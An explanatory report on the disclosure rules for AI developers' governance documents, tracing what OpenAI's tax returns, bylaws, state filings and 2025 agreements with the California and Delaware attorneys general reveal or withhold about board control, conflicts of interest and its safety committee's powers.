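# Whether AI developers should have to publish their governance documents, and what nonprofit filings show

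## What governance documents are, and who already has to show them

Governance documents determine who controls an organisation and how its leaders must handle conflicts of interest. They include the charter, the bylaws, board committee mandates, the conflict-of-interest policy and, in some organisations, a trust or shareholder agreement that lets people outside the board choose directors or block decisions. Few people other than lawyers and investors normally read them.

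OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and still has one at the top of its structure. At its competitor Anthropic, a body of trustees elects a majority of the directors. Supporters of such arrangements expect them to keep commercial pressure from deciding every question about safety. To judge whether they can, an outsider has to read the governance documents, which set out who picks the trustees, whom the nonprofit's board can dismiss, and which committee can hold back a model. Some critics therefore want the law to make AI developers publish these documents. American law already requires some organisations to publish part of theirs, and it requires far more from charities than from companies. OpenAI is subject to both sets of rules because it is a charity with a company underneath it.

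### The documents and the questions they answer

Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation, also called a charter, with a state. The certificate sets out the corporation's name, its purpose and its stock, if it has any. The bylaws, which are the internal rules on elections, meetings and votes, usually determine who appoints the directors and who can remove them.

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, contains the certificate of incorporation and the bylaws from the laboratory's early days as a small research charity, and it shows why readers need both. The certificate has eight short articles. In the third, the founders promise technology that "will benefit the public"; the seventh provides that the corporation shall have no members. The eleven pages of bylaws make the serving directors the members, which seems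 to conflict with the seventh article, and give those members the exclusive right to elect directors, to remove them with or without cause, and to amend the bylaws. A reader of the certificate alone would not have learned that the board chose its own directors and that nobody outside it could vote to dismiss one.

More often, a committee's mandate determines who can stop a model's release, and that mandate may be only a board resolution. Under OpenAI's early bylaws, a majority of the directors could create a board committee with as few as one member and give it most of the board's powers, "to the extent provided in the resolution". They could also create advisory committees, which could make recommendations and carry out the board's decisions under its supervision, but could not make decisions on the board's behalf. Two "safety committees" could therefore have completely different powers,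 and a reader would need to see the resolution to know which kind each one was.

The conflict-of-interest policy sets out what directors and officers must declare and when they must stand aside. Bylaws tend to cover only the legal minimum. OpenAI's provided that a contract with a director's other company would not be void for that reason alone if the board knew the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors approved it in good faith, or if the contract was fair to the corporation. The interested director could count towards the quorum. Otherwise, the bylaws only required directors and officers to comply with whatever conflict policies the corporation had. That left the policy to define what counts as an interest, how large a shareholding matters and who checks the declarations.

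Trust agreements and shareholder agreements are contracts that can give trustees or investors the power to appoint directors or veto a decision. Someone who reads only the certificate and the bylaws may miss that power if it comes from a contract between other parties.

### What a private Delaware company has to show

Many American companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware. A private company there must put one governance document on the public record, its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's has a stamp from the state's Division of Corporations dated 8 December 2015. Delaware does not collect bylaws, committee mandates or conflict-of-interest policies, which stay in the company's own files. OpenAI's bylaws required the corporation's secretary to give copies of the certificate and bylaws to any member or director who asked, and did not mention anyone else.

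Stockholders can also seek access to a company's books and records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. The legislature recently changed the standards for such access to spare corporations "undue burdens", according to a law-firm memorandum, *Significant Delaware Corporation Law Amendments Enacted*. The general public never had this right. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose much more under federal securities rules.

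Some AI developers are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Section 366 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement, at least once every two years, on how it has promoted that benefit and the affected people's interests. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

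Section 366 does not require a PBC to show this statement to the public. A company's certificate or bylaws may require public disclosure, more frequent statements, or certification by a third party. If the disclosure requirement is in the bylaws, an outsider may not be able to read it. Press accounts that describe a yearly public report have probably confused Delaware's rule with that of other states. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a law firm's introduction to the subject, explains that benefit corporations elsewhere typically must make an annual report available to the public.

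Enforcement is also limited to stockholders. To sue over how directors balance interests, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, 2% is about $2 billion. The company's public benefit does not give directors a duty to members of the public. Owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when weighing profit against that benefit, which is one more reason the company's own conflict policy would be worth reading.

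### What a charity has to show

US charities are exempt from federal income tax, and in return they must accept a degree of public inspection that private companies do not face. Section 6104 of the Internal Revenue Code lets anyone who asks see a charity's annual returns and its original application for exemption.

The usual return is Form 990, which charities above a certain size file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A charity must keep each return available to the public for three years. The application for tax exemption, normally on Form 1023, has no such limit, and its attachments make it more useful for studying governance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public inspection and distribution of applications for tax exemption* (2006) defines the application to include the form, all documents that the IRS requires with it, anything else the applicant sent in support, such as a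 legal brief, and the IRS's letters in reply. The list of exceptions to disclosure, which includes donors' names, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

The attachments will nearly always include the charter, because every applicant except those using the short Form 1023-EZ must send an exact copy of its organising document, as the IRS's *Exempt organizations* page on the subject explains. An applicant that has adopted bylaws should include a current copy, according to the IRS guide *Application, Approval, and Appeal Procedures*, and the IRS has a standard letter to request them if they are missing. Applicants without bylaws must explain how they select their governing body. The attachments are less certain to include a conflict-of-interest policy. The IRS prints a sample policy in the Form 1023 instructions, as its page *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*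 mentions, but the public can see a charity's own policy only if the charity put it in the file.

*Form 990 Series Public Disclosure Memo* (2022), a guide to these rules, says that the articles, bylaws and conflict policy submitted with the application stay open to the public for as long as the organisation exists, but no federal rule requires it to show the current versions. A charity that rewrote its bylaws a year after the IRS approved it can keep handing out the old ones indefinitely and still comply fully.

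Anyone may inspect the documents at the charity's principal office during business hours and take notes, though the charity may have an employee in the room. Someone who asks for copies in person should normally get them the same day. If the request is in writing, including by email, the charity has 30 days. It may charge for copying and postage. If the charity has posted an exact copy online, it does not have to supply copies, but it must still allow inspection.

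A charity can refuse only on narrow grounds, and it needs the IRS's agreement for the important ones. It may black out donors' names and addresses. To withhold a trade secret in the supporting papers, it must ask the IRS, which has to agree that disclosure would harm the organisation. The IRS must also withhold material whose release would hurt national defence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Tax-exempt organization subject to harassment campaign* (2006), a charity may ignore requests that are part of a harassment campaign only after an IRS official has determined that there is one. Someone whom a charity has turned away can also ask the IRS, which opens returns and applications to inspection itself.

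The individuals responsible for a charity's refusal must pay the penalties themselves. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* page lists a penalty of $20 a day, up to $10,000 for each return and with no limit for an application. The Internal Revenue Code's *Sec. 6685 Assessable penalty with respect to public inspection requirements* adds $5,000 for each return or application if the refusal is wilful. Withholding an application for a whole year would therefore cost $7,300, or $12,300 if the refusal was wilful. That is a significant sum for a small charity, but an organisation that controls a large AI company would hardly notice it, so the rule's force there must come from the clear duty and the embarrassment of breaking it.

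### The governance questions on Form 990

Form 990 is mostly about money, but Part VI covers governance, management and disclosure, and every organisation that files the full form must complete it. (The shorter Form 990-EZ has no such part.) Any recent filing shows the wording, for example OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024). The charity must state how many voting directors it has, how many of them are independent, and whether members or other persons can elect directors or approve the board's decisions. On line 4 it reports whether it has made significant changes to its governing documents since the previous return, and if so it describes them on Schedule O, a supplement for written explanations. In principle, a reader could start with the bylaws in the exemption application and follow the amendments year by year, as far as the charity's descriptions of them allow.

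On line 12, an organisation reports whether it had a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether directors, officers and key employees had to disclose each year any interests that could give rise to conflicts, and whether it regularly monitored and enforced the policy and, if so, how. A charity can answer yes to all three questions and add a sentence about annual reminders without disclosing any of the policy's text. Filers do not attach governing documents to the return either, as the filing-software vendor Tax990 explains in *Should I attach a copy of my governing documents*.

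For line 19, the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) tell filers to explain on Schedule O whether and how they made their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public that year. Filers that made none available must enter "No documents available to the public," which is a complete and lawful answer. The IRS adds that federal tax law does not require filers to publish these documents unless they were part of a form that is itself public, such as Form 1023. *Governing Body Policies and Disclosure Sections of the Form 990*, by the accounting firm Kahn Litwin, tells clients that "no" is as acceptable as "yes" on this question.

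So a charity must answer line 19 but does not have to publish the documents. The answer also covers only the tax year that has ended. If a charity writes that its documents are available upon request, as OpenAI did for 2021, section 6104 does not then require it to supply them the next year. But the answer is still a statement of fact in a return that an officer signs under penalties of perjury.

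The IRS asks about these policies even though the tax code does not require them. It added the questions when it redesigned the form for 2008, and the draft *2008 Form 990 Core (Parts VI) Instructions* (2008) explains that the IRS considers such policies and procedures "to generally improve tax compliance". The IRS's *Form 990, Part VI* (2013), a later set of answers to common questions, adds that the agency uses the replies to assess the risk that an organisation is breaking tax law. Charities have taken the questions as encouragement to adopt the policies. Kahn Litwin treats the policy questions as a guide to what the IRS considers best practice, and the 2022 memo reports that some advisers believe going without the policies may make an audit more likely. The pressure is weak on line 19, because the IRS has written out the negative answer for filers to copy.

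Two schedules require charities to report matters that a conflict policy would cover. One of them, Schedule L, concerns dealings with insiders. Subject to thresholds and exceptions, a charity must complete it if the charity lent money to an insider, borrowed from one, gave one a grant, did business with one, or took part in an "excess benefit transaction", in which an insider receives more than he or she gives. Insiders include current and former directors and officers, founders, substantial donors, their relatives, and companies more than 35% controlled by such people. The ownership test would therefore not require a charity to report a purchase from a supplier in which one director owned 10% of the shares.

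Schedule R lists the charity's related organisations, including subsidiaries and partnerships, but the IRS says a charity generally need not report a for-profit subsidiary's board composition or policies. Schedule L likewise covers transactions to which the charity itself was a party. The rules differ for a wholly owned entity that tax law treats as part of the charity. If the charity makes grants while a separate subsidiary trains the models, signs the computing contracts and employs the staff, the most consequential conflicts of interest can arise in the subsidiary, whose conflict policy Form 990 does not cover. The form was designed for hospitals, universities and foundations, and for an AI company under a nonprofit, it collects the most detail about the nonprofit even though most of the activity is in the company.

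### State registries

States also regulate charities. A charity may have to register in any state where it holds assets or solicits donations, according to the IRS's *Form 1023 Instructions*, and Section 6104 lets the IRS share returns and other information with state attorneys general and tax officers. States differ in what they collect and what they make public, but a state registry can hold documents that neither the IRS nor Delaware has.

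The California attorney general's registry is the obvious place to look for an AI laboratory's governance documents. The registration form that OpenAI used required a corporation to attach its articles with all amendments, its current bylaws, its Form 1023 and the IRS's letter of approval, which is why OpenAI's 2016 bylaws can be read today. But the registry doesn't have these documents until the organization files them, and it may file late. The form required registration within 30 days of first receiving assets. OpenAI gave that date as 7 January 2016, and the attorney general's office stamped the form as received on 28 August 2017, almost twenty months later. An initial registration, like the exemption application, contains only the bylaws in force when it was filed.

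### A request for six documents

Suppose a charity incorporated in Delaware controls an AI company. In 2016 it registered in California and applied for tax exemption on the full Form 1023, attaching its certificate of incorporation and bylaws. It adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2018 and rewrote its bylaws in 2023. In 2024 its board passed a resolution creating a safety committee. It filed its 2024 Form 990 in November 2025. On 1 March 2026 a member of the public emails the head office and asks for the six documents below.

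| Document | Must the charity hand it over? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Form 990 for 2024 | Yes, with its schedules but without donors' names, until November 2028 | The IRS |
| Exemption application of 2016 | Yes, with attachments and IRS letters, for as long as the charity exists | The IRS; California's registry |
| Certificate of incorporation | The 2016 version, as an attachment to the application; later amendments may be refused | Delaware's Division of Corporations, which has every amendment |
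| Current bylaws | No; only the 2016 version, as an attachment | Schedule O of the 2023 return, for a description of the changes |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | No, because it is younger than the application | Line 12 of Form 990, for its existence and a note on enforcement |
| Safety committee's mandate | No | Possibly nowhere, unless the charity has chosen to describe it |

The charity has until 31 March to send the return and the application or direct the requester to exact copies online. If it does neither, she can report the refusal to the IRS, and the charity may face the penalty of $20 a day. She can get the certificate from Delaware without the charity's help, but she can get the other three documents only if the charity chooses to share them. Those documents would show who can currently dismiss a director, what the directors must declare, and whether the safety committee can stop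 a release or only advise against it. Section 6104 doesn't require the charity to send them, so she would have no violation to report if it refused.

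## OpenAI's tax filings and the documents it declined to release

In December 2023, a reporter for the magazine WIRED asked OpenAI for its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements, which are the documents that line 19 of Form 990 covers. WIRED had some reason to expect them, because OpenAI had answered line 19 on its return for 2021 with "Documents available upon request." WIRED reported that OpenAI had given the tax authorities similar assurances since its founding.

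OpenAI told WIRED that its policy on releasing documents had changed, the magazine reported in January 2024. The company sent a financial statement that left out most of its operations, but it did not send its bylaws or conflict-of-interest policy. A spokesperson said that OpenAI followed industry standards and that since 2022 this had meant not giving out other internal documents.

Federal tax law allowed the refusal, because an answer on line 19 covers only the year that has ended. OpenAI's later returns match what the spokesperson said. In its 2023 return, which chief executive Sam Altman signed on 13 November 2024, OpenAI wrote "No documents available to the public except as required by law", and it gave the same answer for 2024. The IRS's ready-made wording for a negative answer stops at "public". OpenAI's extra words make the answer more accurate, because the law requires a charity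 to show the public its exemption application and any attachments.

The appeal to industry standards is harder to check, since the spokesperson did not say which industry. Private technology companies rarely publish their bylaws, while some charities do and others don't. WIRED found that two smaller nonprofits with links to Altman had dropped the same offer. They were OpenResearch, which studies basic income, and UBI Charitable, which supports it. When three linked organisations change the same answer, the most likely explanation is a shared policy or adviser. That would fit OpenAI's claim that the change came before the boardroom crisis of November 2023. The Gates Foundation, however, publishes its bylaws. One foundation doesn't establish a standard, but its example makes it difficult to argue that a very large charity cannot operate with its internal rules public.

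### The board in November 2023

The refusal mattered more because, a few weeks before the request, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and then reinstated him, and hardly anyone outside the organisation could read the rules it had acted under.

The 2023 return gives the dates of that year's changes in OpenAI's leadership. According to OpenAI, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left the board between February and the end of May, and nobody replaced them, which reduced the board from nine members to six. In November four of the six, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive. The return lists 19 November as the date when Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ceased to be directors. Emmett Shear ran the organisation for ten days. On 29 November Altman became chief executive again, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board,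 and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined it. D'Angelo was the only director who served for the whole year.

Schedule O of the same return partly explains how this was possible. The organisation's members "are the individuals that serve from time to time as the directors", and they elect the directors. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws had the same arrangement, so at least that feature seems to have survived. Employees and investors who wanted Altman back therefore had no vote. They could threaten to leave or to withhold money, but only the directors could change the board.

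The bylaws in force in 2023 would have shown how much notice a director had to receive before a meeting, whether four directors could act in writing without telling the other two, and how many votes it took to remove a director. They would also have shown what the three directors left at the end of the year could do by themselves. According to Schedule O, members must approve amendments to the governing documents "as well as certain material transactions", but it doesn't identify the transactions. With a three-person board, two votes may have been enough to approve such a transaction, but a reader would need the bylaws to be sure.

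The conflict-of-interest policy mattered because Altman had investments in other companies, some of which did business with OpenAI or might do so. The policy would have shown what he had to declare to the new board and whether the board could make him stand aside from a decision.

### What an outsider could still get

Anyone can still ask for OpenAI's exemption application, in which the founders told the IRS that the laboratory did not plan to take part in developing commercial products. Several years later, OpenAI was selling subscriptions to ChatGPT. An organisation may change its plans after the IRS approves it, so the application doesn't prove that anyone misled the agency. But it lets the public compare OpenAI's original plans with what it did later, and OpenAI cannot withdraw it.

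The early bylaws in California's registry are still useful for understanding the basic design, but they date from when the charity employed the researchers itself and had no company under it.

Neither source includes the governing documents of the companies that OpenAI created later, and OpenAI's own returns suggest why those documents matter. On Form 990, a charity that takes part in a joint venture with a taxable business must state whether it has followed a written policy or procedure to protect its exempt status. OpenAI ticked yes for both 2023 and 2024. On Schedule O, however, it wrote in both years that it had no written joint venture policy with its for-profit subsidiaries, and listed steps it had taken instead. One was to require the subsidiaries to have terms in their governing documents that put the charitable purpose ahead of maximising profits for the other participants.

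Those terms are probably the most important passage in any OpenAI document of the period for judging whether the nonprofit can restrain the company. OpenAI relied on them in a signed tax return as evidence that it deserved its tax exemption, yet the public had no right to read them. They might have required the company's managers to put the mission first in every decision, or only allowed them to do so.

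The list of steps also changed. For 2021, when there was one main partnership, OpenAI included "preventing the Partnership from engaging in activities that would jeopardize the organization's exemption". The lists for 2023 and 2024 omit that step and add a structure in which the subsidiaries' activities "would not flow through to the Organization". The legal difference may be small, but without the underlying agreements, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI dropped a restriction or only changed the wording.

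### Nine years of returns

The news organisation ProPublica collects nonprofits' tax returns in a public database. Its entry *Openai Inc* gives the figures and listed officers for every year from 2016 to 2024. The last row below comes from press reports of the 2025 return.

| Tax year | Total assets at year-end | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.7 million | First full year; Elon Musk and Altman are among the directors |
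| 2017 | $10.5 million | Brockman and Holden Karnofsky appear as directors |
| 2018 | $25.9 million | Musk resigns on 21 February; D'Angelo, McCauley and Sue Yoon appear |
| 2019 | $31.0 million | Hoffman appears; the company takes over most of the staff |
| 2020 | $21.4 million | Zilis appears; Yoon is gone |
| 2021 | $20.0 million | Toner and Hurd appear |
| 2022 | $18.8 million | Karnofsky is gone |
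| 2023 | $22.7 million | Eight directors leave and two join |
| 2024 | $14.7 million | Altman and five new directors join |
| 2025 | About $167 billion | The charity receives shares in the reorganised company |

The names don't give a reliable count of the board, because ProPublica lists everyone who served at any time in the year and the job titles are ambiguous. Sutskever is listed as "research director" up to 2021 and "director" from 2022, which may reflect a change of wording rather than a new board seat. Part VI of the return gives the number of voting members at the end of the year. The returns for 2023 and 2024, before and after the new board had settled in, compare as follows.

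| | Return for 2023 | Return for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of signature | 13 November 2024 | 17 November 2025 |
| Voting directors | 3, all independent | 9, of whom 8 independent |
| Significant changes to governing documents (line 4) | No | Yes: the change of name to OpenAI Foundation |
| Written conflict policy, yearly disclosure, enforcement (line 12) | Yes to all three | Yes to all three |
| Governing documents, conflict policy and accounts (line 19) | "No documents available to the public except as required by law" | The same |
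| Mission | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | To ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |

Form 990 discloses events long after they happen. Altman signed the return covering the November 2023 crisis almost a year after it, and by then the board had changed again. A journalist writing in December 2023 could learn nothing about the crisis from the form.

Line 4 asks about changes since the charity filed its previous return, so the answer can cover changes made after the tax year ended. On its 2024 return, OpenAI answered yes and explained on Schedule O that it had changed its name on 28 October 2025, the day it completed the reorganisation of its entire corporate structure. The name change may have been the only significant amendment to the charity's own documents. Schedule O describes no others, but a reader would have to order the amended certificate from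 Delaware to check, and still could not see the bylaws.

The "no" on the 2023 return covers the period up to November 2024, in which OpenAI enlarged its board and created its Safety and Security Committee. Neither step necessarily requires amending the charter or bylaws, and the IRS's instructions do not ask charities to report policies that a board adopts by resolution without such an amendment. A board can therefore create its main safety body, give it any powers it chooses and truthfully report no change.

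OpenAI did mention the committee elsewhere in the return, in the description of its programmes for 2024. It wrote that it had formed the committee in May 2024 to oversee the most important safety and security measures in building and releasing its models. The director Zico Kolter chaired the committee by the time OpenAI filed the return. Over 90 days the committee made recommendations on independent governance, security, transparency, collaboration and the safety frameworks, and OpenAI says it adopted them all. This is more than the form requires. But "oversee" could mean that the committee can veto releases or only that it receives reports about them.

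### Answers about conflicts of interest

The returns show that OpenAI tightened its handling of conflicts, though it would not release the policy. In its return for 2021, OpenAI wrote that the secretary reminded board members and officers of the policy each year and answered any questions. It repeated the sentence word for word for 2023, the year of the crisis, which suggests that the board regularly enforced the policy only through these reminders.

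The 2024 entry is quite different. OpenAI says directors and officers must now disclose potential conflicts, confirm each year that they comply with the policy, and complete a disclosure form. The board's Audit Committee, made up entirely of independent directors, oversees the process. On paper, this is a considerable improvement. It also counts in favour of Form 990, because a charity had to describe its own procedure and readers could compare the description with an earlier one. But OpenAI doesn't define a conflict in the entry, set a threshold for shareholdings or say whether any director has ever stood aside.

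Other parts of the form cover actual dealings with insiders. ProPublica marks OpenAI's 2016 and 2017 returns as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions, but not its later returns. For 2023 and 2024, OpenAI answered no to every question about loans, grants or business involving insiders. Serious conflicts could still have existed elsewhere in the group, because those answers cover only the charity's own dealings and by then the company signed nearly all the contracts.

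According to the pay sections of the filings, the three directors in office at the end of 2023 received no pay that year. In 2024 all eight independent directors received pay, totalling $971,226. The amounts ranged from $53,494 for Kolter, who joined during the year, to $143,702 for Summers. All of the money came from related organisations rather than the charity, and the only related organisations OpenAI lists are its for-profit companies.

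So the companies paid the people who were supposed to supervise them on the charity's behalf. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a parent's directors often receive their fees from a subsidiary, the sums are modest for a business of this size, and under the form's rules a director who receives ordinary directors' fees still counts as independent. The practice was not entirely new, since Zilis and Hurd each received $75,000 from related organisations in 2022. But a board resolution or committee mandate would be the place to find out who sets the fees and whether the company could reduce them, and neither is public.

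OpenAI disclosed less about equity. In both years it reported that three people listed on the return took part in an arrangement that gave them profits interests in a related organisation. A profits interest is a right to share in a company's later gains, and it has no liquidation value when granted. The form requires filers to list the people and the amounts. OpenAI gave the number of people and the tax rules that put the value at zero, but it did not name the three or estimate what their interests had become worth. Anyone studying conflicts of interest would want those names first, because a person with a profits interest gains when the company puts growth ahead of caution.

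The charity's 2024 return gives far more detail about its grants, listing $7.6 million by recipient, address and purpose, down to $50,000 for Recidiviz, a criminal justice nonprofit. About $4.9 million went to universities and research groups for "superalignment", OpenAI's term for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The public can find out that Cornell University received $150,000, but not whether OpenAI's safety committee can delay a product.

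### The word "safely"

The change in OpenAI's mission statement became public because filers must restate their mission in each year's tax return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, compared the returns for 2023 and 2024 and wrote about the missing word in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. The site posted copies of both returns with his annotations.

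For 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also said it aimed to develop and responsibly deploy "safe AI technology" and to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. A year later, its full mission statement was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

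The removal of "safely" got most of the attention, but the removal of the phrase about financial return may be more informative because it coincides with a change that outsiders can confirm. OpenAI signed the new statement three weeks after a reorganisation meant to make its for-profit arm easier to invest in. The nonprofit now held a large block of that company's shares, so it could hardly call itself indifferent to returns.

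The deletion may not show that OpenAI's purpose changed. The statement on Form 990 describes the mission, and changing it does not amend the purpose clause in the charity's certificate of incorporation. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), published when OpenAI announced its reorganisation in October 2025, gave the mission in nearly the same words as the shorter version, so whoever prepared the return may have copied the current slogan. The 2024 return also still contains the older language about a page later, where OpenAI explains that it formed the safety committee in recognition of the importance of AI "that safely benefits humanity".

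The deletion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety than it did, since a mission statement need not reflect how seriously a company takes safety. The episode is better evidence about disclosure. If OpenAI had needed to publish the statement only once, at its founding, it could have reworded it without leaving two signed versions for a scholar to compare. The form did not require OpenAI to explain the change, and OpenAI did not do so on Schedule O, so readers had to guess whether the board had debated the new wording or even noticed it.

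### From $15 million to $167 billion

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, has pointed out that Form 990 captures an organisation like OpenAI poorly. In 2018, when the charity still did the research itself, it spent $51.5 million, according to ProPublica. In 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the charity reported revenue of $44,485, nearly all of it investment income. Its only paid employee in 2024 was the treasurer and secretary, who received $12,933 from the charity. Taken alone, these returns would make OpenAI look like a small grant-making body with a declining bank balance.

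This is because the return covers the charity's own accounts. OpenAI does name its companies on Schedule R. It listed six for 2023 and thirteen for 2024, after adding subsidiaries in places such as Ireland, Japan and Singapore. It describes the activity of each as "Research and Technology" and leaves the income and assets columns blank. In a note, OpenAI explains that the charity had a small investment interest in the companies and a right to all profits above a cap on what investors and employees could earn. In 2024 the companies allocated the charity no income or loss.

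That right to the profits above the cap might have been worth a great deal or nothing, depending on how far AI spread through the economy. OpenAI's 2024 balance sheet listed zero under every investment heading, and $14.1 million of its $14.7 million in total assets was cash. The balance sheet also did not list the charity's control of the companies as an asset, though that control was why people cared about the charity's governance.

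On its 2023 return, OpenAI reported that the charity was included in consolidated, independently audited financial statements. Consolidated statements combine a parent's accounts with those of the entities it controls, so they would have given outsiders a much better view of the group than the return did. OpenAI's negative answer on line 19 applied to these statements too. For 2024, it reported no audited statements, either separate or consolidated.

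The reorganisation of October 2025 replaced the charity's right to distant profits with ordinary equity, which accountants can value. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, put the charity's stake at about $130 billion on the day of the announcement. The New York Times covered the charity's 2025 tax return on 1 December 2026. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief from the same week, gives the charity's assets at the end of 2025 as about $167 billion, mostly shares in the company. That is more than 11,000 times the figure for the year before, and more than the assets of Harvard University or the Gates Foundation.

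Almost all of the increase came from events that a reader of the earlier returns could not have followed. The charity had controlled the same business a year earlier, when its return showed $15 million. Part VI contains the same questions about the board for a charity with $167 billion as for one with $15 million.

Grants rose much more slowly than assets. The 2025 return shows about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations, according to TMTPost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) similarly reported awards to 208 groups working on issues such as AI literacy and veterans' mental health. The foundation gave away about 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets it held at the end of the year. The comparison is a little unfair because it had held the shares for only two months and could not easily spend them. According to TMTPost, the foundation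 approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months before the report.

With that much money to distribute, the charity now has its own conflicts of interest to manage, separate from the company's. Its directors decide who receives grants, when to sell shares and how hard to press the business that gives those shares their value. TMTPost's brief covers the assets and the grants but not OpenAI's answer on line 19.

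## The 2025 agreements between OpenAI and two attorneys general

OpenAI's tax returns did not show whether its Safety and Security Committee could stop the release of a model or only comment on it. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general made clear that the committee can stop a release. OpenAI put this in writing because it wanted to reorganise, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object. Both asked for commitments before they would agree not to.

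### How the negotiation came about

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that hold assets or do business in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

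Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to turn its nonprofit into a for-profit company. Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and a separate nonprofit would pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. In April 2025 a group of foundations, unions and civic organisations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The signatories included the California Endowment, the Omidyar Network and a Teamsters council, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

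By the time of that letter, OpenAI had already agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, describes itself as a driving force behind Bonta's investigation. The department and the coalition both have an interest in claiming credit, but the sequence of events suggests that the pressure worked.

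Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection the next day. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations", which he said had secured concessions on charitable assets, safety and keeping OpenAI in California.

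### The new structure

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares, Class N common stock, in the company OpenAI Group PBC. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed, the foundation's board has the "sole power" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the foundation holds those shares. The board also has the power to remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole".

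The company's corporate filings explain the omission. Someone who read only the memorandum could easily have missed that other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could therefore push out a director they considered too devoted to the mission, although the foundation would choose the replacement. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original conversion plan, points out these voting rules in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

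The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its public benefit, sell the business or create new shares that vote on directors. The company's directors can weigh profit against the mission in most decisions, as in any public benefit corporation, but they may consider only the mission on "safety and security issues".

The agreements give the nonprofit less authority than it had before. Not For Private Gain concluded that the mission took priority over profit in every decision under the old structure, would have done so in none under the December 2024 proposal, and now does so only in decisions about safety and security. The public therefore learned much more about the nonprofit's powers at the same time as those powers shrank.

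The foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. When the reorganisation closed, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the company's board. If the foundation's directors considered dismissing one of the company's directors, nearly all of them would be voting on a fellow board member or on themselves. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties, provided by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. The training may help a conscientious director, but it doesn't make the foundation's board independent.

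### Who receives each document

The restructuring agreements involve many documents, but OpenAI has to publish only a few. The table sorts the California memorandum's terms by who receives each document. "Neither" means the memorandum does not require OpenAI to send the document to anyone, although officials may have seen a version during their review.

| What OpenAI agreed to do | Who receives the paper |
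|---|---|
| Report at least once a year on the company's progress toward its mission | The public |
| Publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles | The public |
| Put the safety rule in the company's certificate of incorporation | The public, through Delaware's Division of Corporations |
| Sign a contract giving the Safety and Security Committee an approval right over the company | The attorney general, with any material amendments |
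| Give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | The attorney general |
| Give 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N shares or a headquarters outside California | The attorney general |
| Maintain governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies | Neither |
| Set up audit, pay and nominating committees made up of independent directors | Neither |
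| Sign an agreement to supply the foundation with staff and services | Neither |
| Have a second director who serves only on the foundation's board | Neither, although OpenAI announces new directors |

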